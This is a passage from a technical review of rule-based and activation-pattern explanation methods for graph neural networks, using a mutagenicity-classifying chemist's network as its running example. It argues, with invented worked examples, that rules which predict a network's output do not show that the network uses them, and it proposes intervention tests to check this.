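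LogiX's rules matched the networks' predictions about as often as GraphTrail's did, and slightly more often on Mutagenicity. The methods differed most when Ragno and colleagues trained a new network on BA-2Motifs with random numbers as node features. GraphTrail could not produce any rules because it needs nodes that fall into discrete categories, while LogiX's rules still matched the network's prediction on every graph.

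Showing what a LogiX rule looks like in a molecule is harder, because the rule's thresholds apply to the pooled embedding. Ragno and colleagues mark the nodes whose own embeddings meet all the conditions of a rule and collect the connected pieces. In the three-node example, the sum of $h_1$ is 3, which meets the condition, but no single node is above 2, so this procedure would mark nothing. LogicXGNN has a similar difficulty, because it also takes thresholds from pooled embeddings and applies them to nodes. It uses mean pooling, so if the mean is above the threshold, at least one node must be too, but a node can also be above the threshold when the mean is far below it.

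Ragno and colleagues also warn that finding all the rules may take a long time, because each added component can double the number of combinations of conditions. The size of the molecules does not affect this number.

### Removing redundant structure

LogicXGNN represents each predicate by complete ego-graphs, much of which may be irrelevant to the prediction. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, argue that this irrelevant structure can be specific to individual nodes and make the rules less general. They therefore reduce each explanation to a minimal sufficient one before learning any rules. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same however the rest of the input changes, and minimal if removing any part makes it insufficient.

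Checking every possible change is impractical for most networks. Cavalcante and Rocha therefore use simple graph convolution (SGC), a network without ReLU or any other non-linear step between its layers. Their main task is to classify papers in a citation network by topic, using the words in each paper and in the papers up to two links away. In an SGC, each word at each paper adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the predicted topic's lead over a rival topic. If $S$ is the set of words in the explanation, the smallest possible lead is

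$$\text{worst-case lead} = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, \delta_i).$$

Words in $S$ stay in place. The worst case removes every other word that supports the prediction and keeps every other word that counts against it. The explanation is sufficient if the result is not negative for any rival.

Suppose there is one rival and four words contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2, for a lead of 7. The method starts with all four words and tries to drop them one at a time. Dropping the −2 does not change the worst-case lead. Dropping the 1 lowers it to 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, and dropping the 3 lowers it to 5 − 2 = 3. Dropping the 5 as well would lower it to −2, so that word stays and is the whole explanation.

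A prediction can have more than one minimal explanation. If the method tries removing the largest contribution first, it can drop the 5, since 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, and it ends with the 3 as the explanation. Cavalcante and Rocha process words in a fixed order, so their results are repeatable, but a different order could give different explanations and therefore different rules. Their guarantee covers only the removal of other words, so adding a new word could still change the prediction.

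They then describe each paper by which words appear in its explanation and at what distance, and fit a decision tree to the SGC's predictions. For comparison, they run LogicXGNN on the same networks with the same maximum depth of 12.

| Dataset | Minimal explanations: agreement, rules | LogicXGNN: agreement, rules |
|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (synthetic) | 100%, 6 | 100%, 4 |
| Cora | 90.7%, 77 | 78.6%, 318 |
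| Citeseer | 83.5%, 72 | 76.6%, 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9%, 31 | 69.7%, 153 |

The rules are fewer and broader. On Cora, the ten broadest rules cover 80% of the papers, compared with 35% for LogicXGNN.

However, the comparison is unfair to LogicXGNN, because the tree's inputs already reveal much of the answer. The method can compute a minimal explanation only after the SGC has predicted a topic, and it chooses words that support that topic, whereas LogicXGNN's predicates do not depend on the predicted class. With two classes, every word in an explanation supports the predicted class, so a single word would reveal the prediction. The inputs reveal less with the three to seven classes used here, but this still raises the agreement. Because the explanations depend on the prediction, applying the rules to a new paper also requires running the network first. The comparison is also unfair because Geng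 and colleagues designed LogicXGNN mainly for classifying graphs and only sketched a version for nodes.

A fairer test of the redundancy argument would be to trim LogicXGNN's subgraphs and check whether its rules become shorter without agreeing less with the model's predictions. Minimal explanations can also be long. Half of those on PubMed contain at least 292 word-paper pairs, and the largest contains 45,288. Extending the method to the chemist's network would require a different way of calculating the worst case, because ReLU makes a word's or an atom's contribution depend on everything around it. Cavalcante and Rocha suggest first training an SGC to imitate the other network, but this would add another approximation between the rules and the model.

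### Building the rules into the network

All of these methods leave some disagreement between the rules and the network. *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) avoids this by introducing LogiX-GIN, a network that uses logic layers throughout. Its rules come from the computation that produces the prediction, so there is no surrogate to test for agreement with the network.

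Each layer of LogiX-GIN applies conditions to the number of neighbours with a given property. A rule might require a node to be blue and to have at least two red neighbours, and the next layer can use the result as a property. Rules of this kind belong to graded modal logic. LogiX-GIN can also learn ranges, such as two to four neighbours, because a minimum is not always enough.

Deep stacks of logic layers are difficult to train because the gradients shrink as they pass through many sigmoid functions. Ragno and colleagues first train an ordinary five-layer graph isomorphism network with nearly binary activations. They then train each logic layer to reproduce the corresponding layer of that network, and finally train the whole logic network on the classification task. They describe its accuracy as competitive with other networks.

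The chemist could not use LogiX-GIN to find out why her existing network classified a compound as mutagenic. She would have to train a new logic network, and even if it started as a copy of hers, the final round of training could change how it reaches its predictions. Ragno lists slow training and the restriction to counting nodes in neighbourhoods as limitations, and names chemistry as an area for future work.

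## Whether the patterns show how the model works

After fitting decision trees to their pattern counts, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues concluded that the patterns capture "the inner workings of GNNs well". If that is right, a chemist can read the rules as the steps her network takes to classify a molecule as mutagenic. If one of those steps depended on something irrelevant, such as an element that happened to be common in the mutagenic training examples, she would also know which part of the network to change.

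The argument that the patterns show how the model works rests on two points. The patterns come from the hidden layers, where the network combines activated components "in a path leading to the decision", and a decision tree can reproduce most of the network's predictions from the pattern counts alone. But both points can be true of a network that ignores some of the patterns.

### Prediction, encoding and use

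The claim that a pattern belongs to a network's inner workings could mean any of the following:

- Prediction: someone who knows where the pattern occurs can tell what the network is likely to output.
- Encoding: the pattern responds to some feature of the graph, such as a nitro group.
- Use: the output depends on the pattern's components, so switching them off would change it.

An activation pattern can encode information that helps predict a model's output even if the pattern does not affect that output. Similarly, a car's speedometer encodes the car's speed, and a passenger can use it to predict when the car will arrive, but disconnecting it does not slow the car down.

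The tree's accuracy in mimicking the network shows only that the patterns predict the network's output. The tree would do equally well with patterns that the later layers ignore, as long as those patterns carried information about the molecule. Most patterns will, because the network calculates every hidden component from the atoms and bonds.

Other methods find predictive patterns that do not include hidden components. ARM-Explainer looks for association rules that link node features to the network's predictions. GVEX finds subgraphs that account for the predictions of a class and summarizes them as a smaller set of recurring graph patterns. GnnXemplar uses embeddings to pick representative nodes, then has a language model write rules that describe the nodes' surroundings without mentioning the embeddings. If such rules predicted the output accurately, few people would take that as proof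 of how the hidden layers work, and the same accuracy is no better proof when the rules refer to hidden components.

INSIDE-GNN's fragments and numerical descriptions, and the graphs that DISCERN generates, are evidence of what the patterns encode. DISCERN's graphs are somewhat better evidence because its search runs the network on them. But even a perfect description of what activates a pattern would not show whether the pattern affects anything later in the network.

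### A component that the network ignores

A small invented network shows how far prediction and use can come apart. Its last layer has three components. The network adds up each component over all the nodes of a graph and calculates

$$\text{output} = h_1 - h_2 + 0\cdot h_3.$$

The classifier assigns the graph to class 1 if the output is above zero and to class 0 otherwise. Component 3 has learned the same weights as component 1, so the two have the same value at every node of every graph, but the classifier multiplies component 3 by zero.

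The dataset has 200 graphs of four nodes each. In 100 of them, a single node has $h_1 = h_3 = 1$ and all other values are zero, so the output is 1. In the other 100, a single node has $h_2 = 1$ and the output is −1.

Each component is on at 100 of the 800 nodes. INSIDE-GNN's background model therefore gives each component a probability of 2/3 at a node with two active components, and 1/3 at a node with one. These are the scores:

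| Rule | Bits per graph | Description length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} → 1 | 0.58 | 1.6 | 36.6 |
| {3} → 1 | 0.58 | 1.6 | 36.6 |
| {1, 3} → 1 | 1.17 | 2.2 | 53.2 |
| {2} → 0 | 1.58 | 1.6 | 99.1 |

INSIDE-GNN would choose {1, 3} for class 1 because that pattern has the highest score for the class. The search could not return {1} anyway, since it keeps adding components as long as the pattern still matches the same graphs, and adding a copy of a component already in the pattern never changes which graphs match. A tree that tests whether any node activates {1, 3} then reproduces all 200 predictions.

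Switching components off inside the network gives a different picture:

| Switched off | Output for class 1 graphs | Output for class 0 graphs | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | −1 | – |
| Component 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Component 1 | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Components 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Component 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Component 3, which is half of the rule, has no effect on the network's prediction. Researchers can discover this only by inspecting the classifier's weights or intervening on component 3 itself. The activation matrix can't reveal it because columns 1 and 3 are identical. Altering the graphs, which is how researchers measure fidelity, can't reveal it either, because any change to a graph that turns off component 1 also turns off component 3.

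In the table, switching off the whole rule changes 100 predictions, which makes component 3 look useful if nobody tests it separately. Switching off component 2 changes the output but no predictions, so a test should record the output as well as the predicted class.

An exact copy is unlikely in a real network, but Xuanyuan and colleagues found near-duplicate NO₂ detectors in their MUTAG network. They also found neurons that detected a concept but contributed little to the prediction. In their MUTAG examples, one neuron contributed 1.80 to "mutagenic" and −1.75 to "non-mutagenic", while another contributed 0.03 and 0.00. In the network that classifies films, some neurons that detected well-connected nodes had positive weights for both action and romance. A neuron that adds the same amount to both scores does not change the probabilities.

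### Patterns in the last layer

A network may use every component of a rule without using their combination. An activation pattern requires its components to be on at the same node. In the last layer, whether they are on at the same node makes no difference to the output, because sum, mean and maximum pooling all treat each component separately.

Two graphs with the same number of nodes can have the same pooled vector even if only one contains the pattern {1, 3}. For example, one graph might have a single node with $h_1 = h_3 = 1$, while the other has $h_1 = 1$ at one node and $h_3 = 1$ at a different node. The classifier must then give both graphs the same output, even if it gives component 3 a large weight.

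This matters because INSIDE-GNN's most discriminating rules came from the last layer on four of the six datasets. Such a rule may pick out a certain kind of node very well, for example a floor corner of a house. But a network that pools its last layer in one of these ways acts on six separate totals, one for each component, without checking whether the six components are on together at that node.

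In earlier layers, the combination can matter. The next layer mixes the components before applying ReLU, so it can respond differently to components 1 and 3 together than to either alone. But a graph convolutional network first adds up the vectors of neighbouring nodes. If component 1 is on at a carbon and component 3 is on at the next atom, the effect can therefore be much the same as if both were on at the carbon, although only the second case counts as the pattern.

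### What the rules leave out

A component that is off can be as much a part of the explanation as one that is on. In the invented network, class 0 graphs have an output of −1 partly because $h_1$ is zero at all their nodes. If $h_1$ were 2 at any node, the output would be 1 and the prediction would change. The rule {2} → 0 omits this condition. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues expect that adding the absence of activations to their patterns would describe the network's internal mechanism more deeply.

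The size of an activation can also decide the prediction. If a graph's only active node has $h_1 = 0.9$ and $h_2 = 0.4$, the output is 0.5 and the graph belongs to class 1. If the two values are swapped, the output is −0.5 and the graph belongs to class 0. The rows of zeros and ones are identical, so no tree built on pattern counts could separate these graphs.

The rules also do not show the path that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues refer to, because INSIDE-GNN mines each layer separately. A rule from layer 1 and a rule from layer 2 might be consecutive steps of one calculation, or they might be unrelated. They might be unrelated even if their descriptions are similar, because two unconnected parts of a network can detect the same nitro group.

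An intervention can test whether a rule in one layer acts through a rule in the next. Suppose that switching off a layer 1 rule lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.9 to 0.3. The researcher repeats this while holding the components of a layer 2 rule at their original values, and the probability falls only to 0.8. Most of the effect must therefore pass through the layer 2 rule. She has to hold those components fixed at the neighbouring atoms too, because the layer 1 change travels along the bonds. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which studies language models, calls the part of an effect that passes through later units the indirect effect.

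### How to test whether the network uses a rule

A fuller test of use would have the following steps:

1. Set aside graphs that played no part in mining the rules, and find the nodes in them that activate the rule.
2. Switch off the rule's components at those nodes, let the network recompute everything that depends on them, and record how the output changes. Then do the same for each component alone.
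3. Repeat step 2 with random sets of the same number of components.
4. Repeat the whole procedure, including the mining, on a network with random weights.
5. Retrain the network several times and check whether equivalent rules appear.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) already uses the basic intervention on language models, setting the detected neurons to zero at every position in the text except the first and leaving all other neurons unchanged. The equivalent for a GNN would be to switch off a component at every node. Since a component may belong to several patterns, this would test the component in general, whereas switching it off only at the supporting nodes tests the rule.

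*Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the usual alternatives to setting a component to zero, which are to use its average value, its normal value plus random noise, or its value for a different input. Zero is a natural choice in a network with ReLU, since every component that is off has that value. But if a component is on at 95% of all atoms, setting it to zero at a nitro group may create a combination that the later layers never received in training, and that alone could change the output. The same problem makes fidelity unreliable for cut-up molecules. A useful second version of the test would take the value from an atom of the same element in a molecule of the other class, and a result that holds in both versions is more convincing.

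### Why random sets are needed

Removing almost anything from a small network will change its output somewhat, so an effect means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing other components. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) makes this comparison in a network whose predictions are used to estimate a treatment effect. Removing the neurons that best represented one background variable noticeably changed the estimate, while removing random neurons or the least important ones changed it considerably less. In the earlier layers, however, the effect depended less on which neurons were removed. A researcher who had tested only the important neurons there could easily have overestimated their role.

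For an activation rule, the random sets should come from components that are on at the same nodes, because switching off a component that is already at zero does nothing. This leaves few enough sets to test them all. If ten components are on at a node and the rule has six of them, there are 210 possible sets of six. The researcher can switch off each set in turn and see whether the rule's effect is among, say, the ten largest.

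A good test also shows whether the effect is specific. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this for a model that solves number puzzles, using 1,000 boards where two cells could each be filled immediately. The intervention replaced the activations of the neurons linked to one cell with their average values. The score of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.66. A comparable test on molecules could use compounds that contain both a nitro group and an amine. Switching off a layer 2 rule for nitro groups should then have little effect on the layer 3 patterns that respond to the amine.

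### Why one intervention is not enough

The absence of an effect is harder to interpret, because another component may serve as a backup. The table below compares the invented network's outputs for a class 1 graph with those of another network, which takes the larger of $h_1$ and $h_3$. A two-layer classifier can calculate this maximum.

| Switched off | $h_1 - h_2 + 0\cdot h_3$ | $\max(h_1, h_3) - h_2$ |
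|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Component 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Component 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Components 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |

Switching off component 3 alone has no effect in either network, because the first network's classifier does not use it and component 1 compensates for its loss in the second. Testing components only one at a time would therefore suggest that the second network uses neither component 1 nor component 3. Testing only the whole rule would suggest that the first network uses both. A rule of six components has 63 non-empty subsets, so testing all of them is feasible, but these tests would still miss any backup outside the rule, such as another nitro detector that the mining did not select.

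*The Hydra Effect* describes the same difficulty in language models, where later parts of the network can make up for the removal of an earlier part. It also points out that conditions are more favourable than in most research on causes, because the researcher knows every weight, can read every value and can repeat interventions quickly. Testing each of 60 rules against 20 random sets would take 1,260 passes over the dataset, through a network with only three small layers.

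### Random weights and retraining

Random weights instead test whether a pattern reflects what the network learned. Like a trained network, an untrained one gives identical rows to atoms of the same element in identical surroundings. Its patterns will therefore recur from molecule to molecule, and some will have neat chemical descriptions. In the chain of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, the first component picked out the nitrogen and the oxygen, even though the weights were made up.

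The same comparison would give mimicry accuracy a better baseline. A researcher could mine patterns from the untrained layers and fit a tree that uses them to predict the trained network's output. If these patterns did almost as well as INSIDE-GNN's, most of the agreement between the tree and the trained network would come from the molecules and from the way any GNN processes them.

Interventions can have large effects even in an untrained network, since its output also depends on its components. The rule's rank against random sets is therefore more informative than the size of its effect. If training built the rule into the calculation, intervening on the rule should have a larger effect than intervening on most random sets in the trained network, and this should happen less often in the untrained one.

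The numbering of components is arbitrary, so component 3 in one network may do what component 17 does in another. To check a rule across retrained networks, the researcher can compare the atoms at which each network's rule holds. If two rules each hold at 400 atoms and share 300 of them, the overlap is 300 out of 500, or 60%. A low overlap would be a reason not to describe the rule as something that GNNs in general learn about mutagenicity. It would not prove that the first network ignores its rule, since two networks can solve the same task in different ways.

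### What researchers have tested so far

The evaluations of INSIDE-GNN and ActiMine-GNN alter the input graphs or compare a surrogate with the network. They do not report switching off a rule's components, mining an untrained network or checking the rules across retrained networks. Even so, Raj and Mileo state that ActiMine-GNN's rules capture "the core predictive logic of the model", again because a surrogate agrees with the network's output. They plan to drop or add rules and measure what each contributes. If they change only the rule set and not the network, this would show how much the surrogate depends on a rule, not how much the network does.

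Xuanyuan and colleagues tried removing single neurons from GNNs. They found this a poor measure of a neuron's importance because GNNs learn many redundant neurons, so they proposed a measure based on the classifier's weights instead. For each graph, it multiplies the neuron's pooled value by its weight for each class and takes the variance across classes. It then averages these variances over all graphs. A neuron with a pooled value of 2 and weights of 0.5 and −0.5 contributes 1 and −1, which gives a variance of 1. If both weights are 0.5, it contributes 1 to each class and the variance is 0.

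If the final classifier has a single layer, this is a quick first check for any rule from the last layer. It would have given component 3 in the invented network an importance of zero without any intervention. It does not work for earlier layers, whose components affect the classifier only through later layers.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can also classify correctly while relying on something it should not. Raj and Mileo (2026), in *Towards Semantic Understanding of Graph Neural Network Layers*, propose that hidden activations can reveal such cases. Their method, Functional Semantic Activation Mapping (FSAM), builds a graph in which each node is a hidden component. An edge joins two components whose activations rise and fall together, as measured by rank correlation. A clustering algorithm then divides the components into groups, which the researchers compare with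 the classes.

Raj and Mileo applied FSAM to networks that classify single nodes, such as products in a shop or authors in a collaboration network, and varied the number of layers. Very deep GNNs tend to suffer from oversmoothing, where the embeddings of different nodes become so alike that the classes are hard to separate. Each table cell gives the accuracy, followed by a correlation that they interpret as a sign of overlap between the classes.

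| Layers | Amazon Photos | Coauthor CS | Amazon Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 / 0.681 | 0.98 / 0.589 | 0.89 / 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.96 / 0.650 | 0.97 / 0.756 | 0.91 / 0.630 |
| 3 | 0.94 / 0.752 | 0.96 / 0.819 | 0.88 / 0.785 |
| 4 | 0.93 / 0.780 | 0.95 / 0.834 | 0.86 / 0.917 |

On Amazon Computers, their table shows accuracy falling from 88% with three layers to 86% with four. In the text, however, they write that accuracy recovered to 89% with the fourth layer while the correlation rose to 0.917, and they take this as a case where the network may be "right for the wrong reasons". If the table is correct, accuracy and the separation of the classes both got worse, so there is no unexpected success to explain.

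It is also unclear what the correlation measures. In the text, it relates the similarity of two classes to the number of mistakes between them, but a note under the table describes it as relating FSAM's measures to accuracy. By the first definition, a high value means that the network mostly confuses classes whose activations look alike. Such mistakes are sensible and do not indicate that the network makes its correct predictions for bad reasons.

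Co-activation cannot identify those reasons. Components 1 and 3 of the invented network have a correlation of exactly 1, so FSAM would treat them the same, although the network uses only one of them. To find out whether correct predictions depend on components that several classes share, a researcher would have to switch those components off and check which predictions are still correct. FSAM could still help researchers choose which components to test first.

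### Patterns as scientific hypotheses

Activation rules can still be useful to a chemist. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also want to help scientists learn about their own field, and for that purpose a rule only has to lead them to a hypothesis worth testing. If the atoms that activate a rule share an unfamiliar fragment, the chemist can test compounds with and without it on bacteria. The experiment will show whether the fragment is linked to mutations, regardless of what the network does with the rule.

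From this point of view, component 3 is as good as component 1, because both mark the same atoms and would lead her to the same fragment. She needs an accurate description of those atoms and a network whose predictions hold for new compounds. Some rules may describe the network's mistakes. Retraining helps here, because a fragment that turns up in nine of ten networks is a better lead than one that turns up in one.

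An activation rule that leads back to a known toxicophore, such as a nitro group, saves a researcher no work. The rules would be most valuable if they identified fragments that a direct search of the data had missed, and laboratory tests then confirmed the link to toxicity.

The chemist needs to know which components the network uses if she wants to change it or predict how it will behave on unfamiliar compounds. To make a network smaller without making it less accurate, Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest removing neurons that contribute little, which requires knowing how much each neuron contributes. Repairs require the same knowledge. If components 1 and 3 responded to an element that should not affect the prediction, and the chemist switched off component 3 to correct this, every prediction would stay the same.
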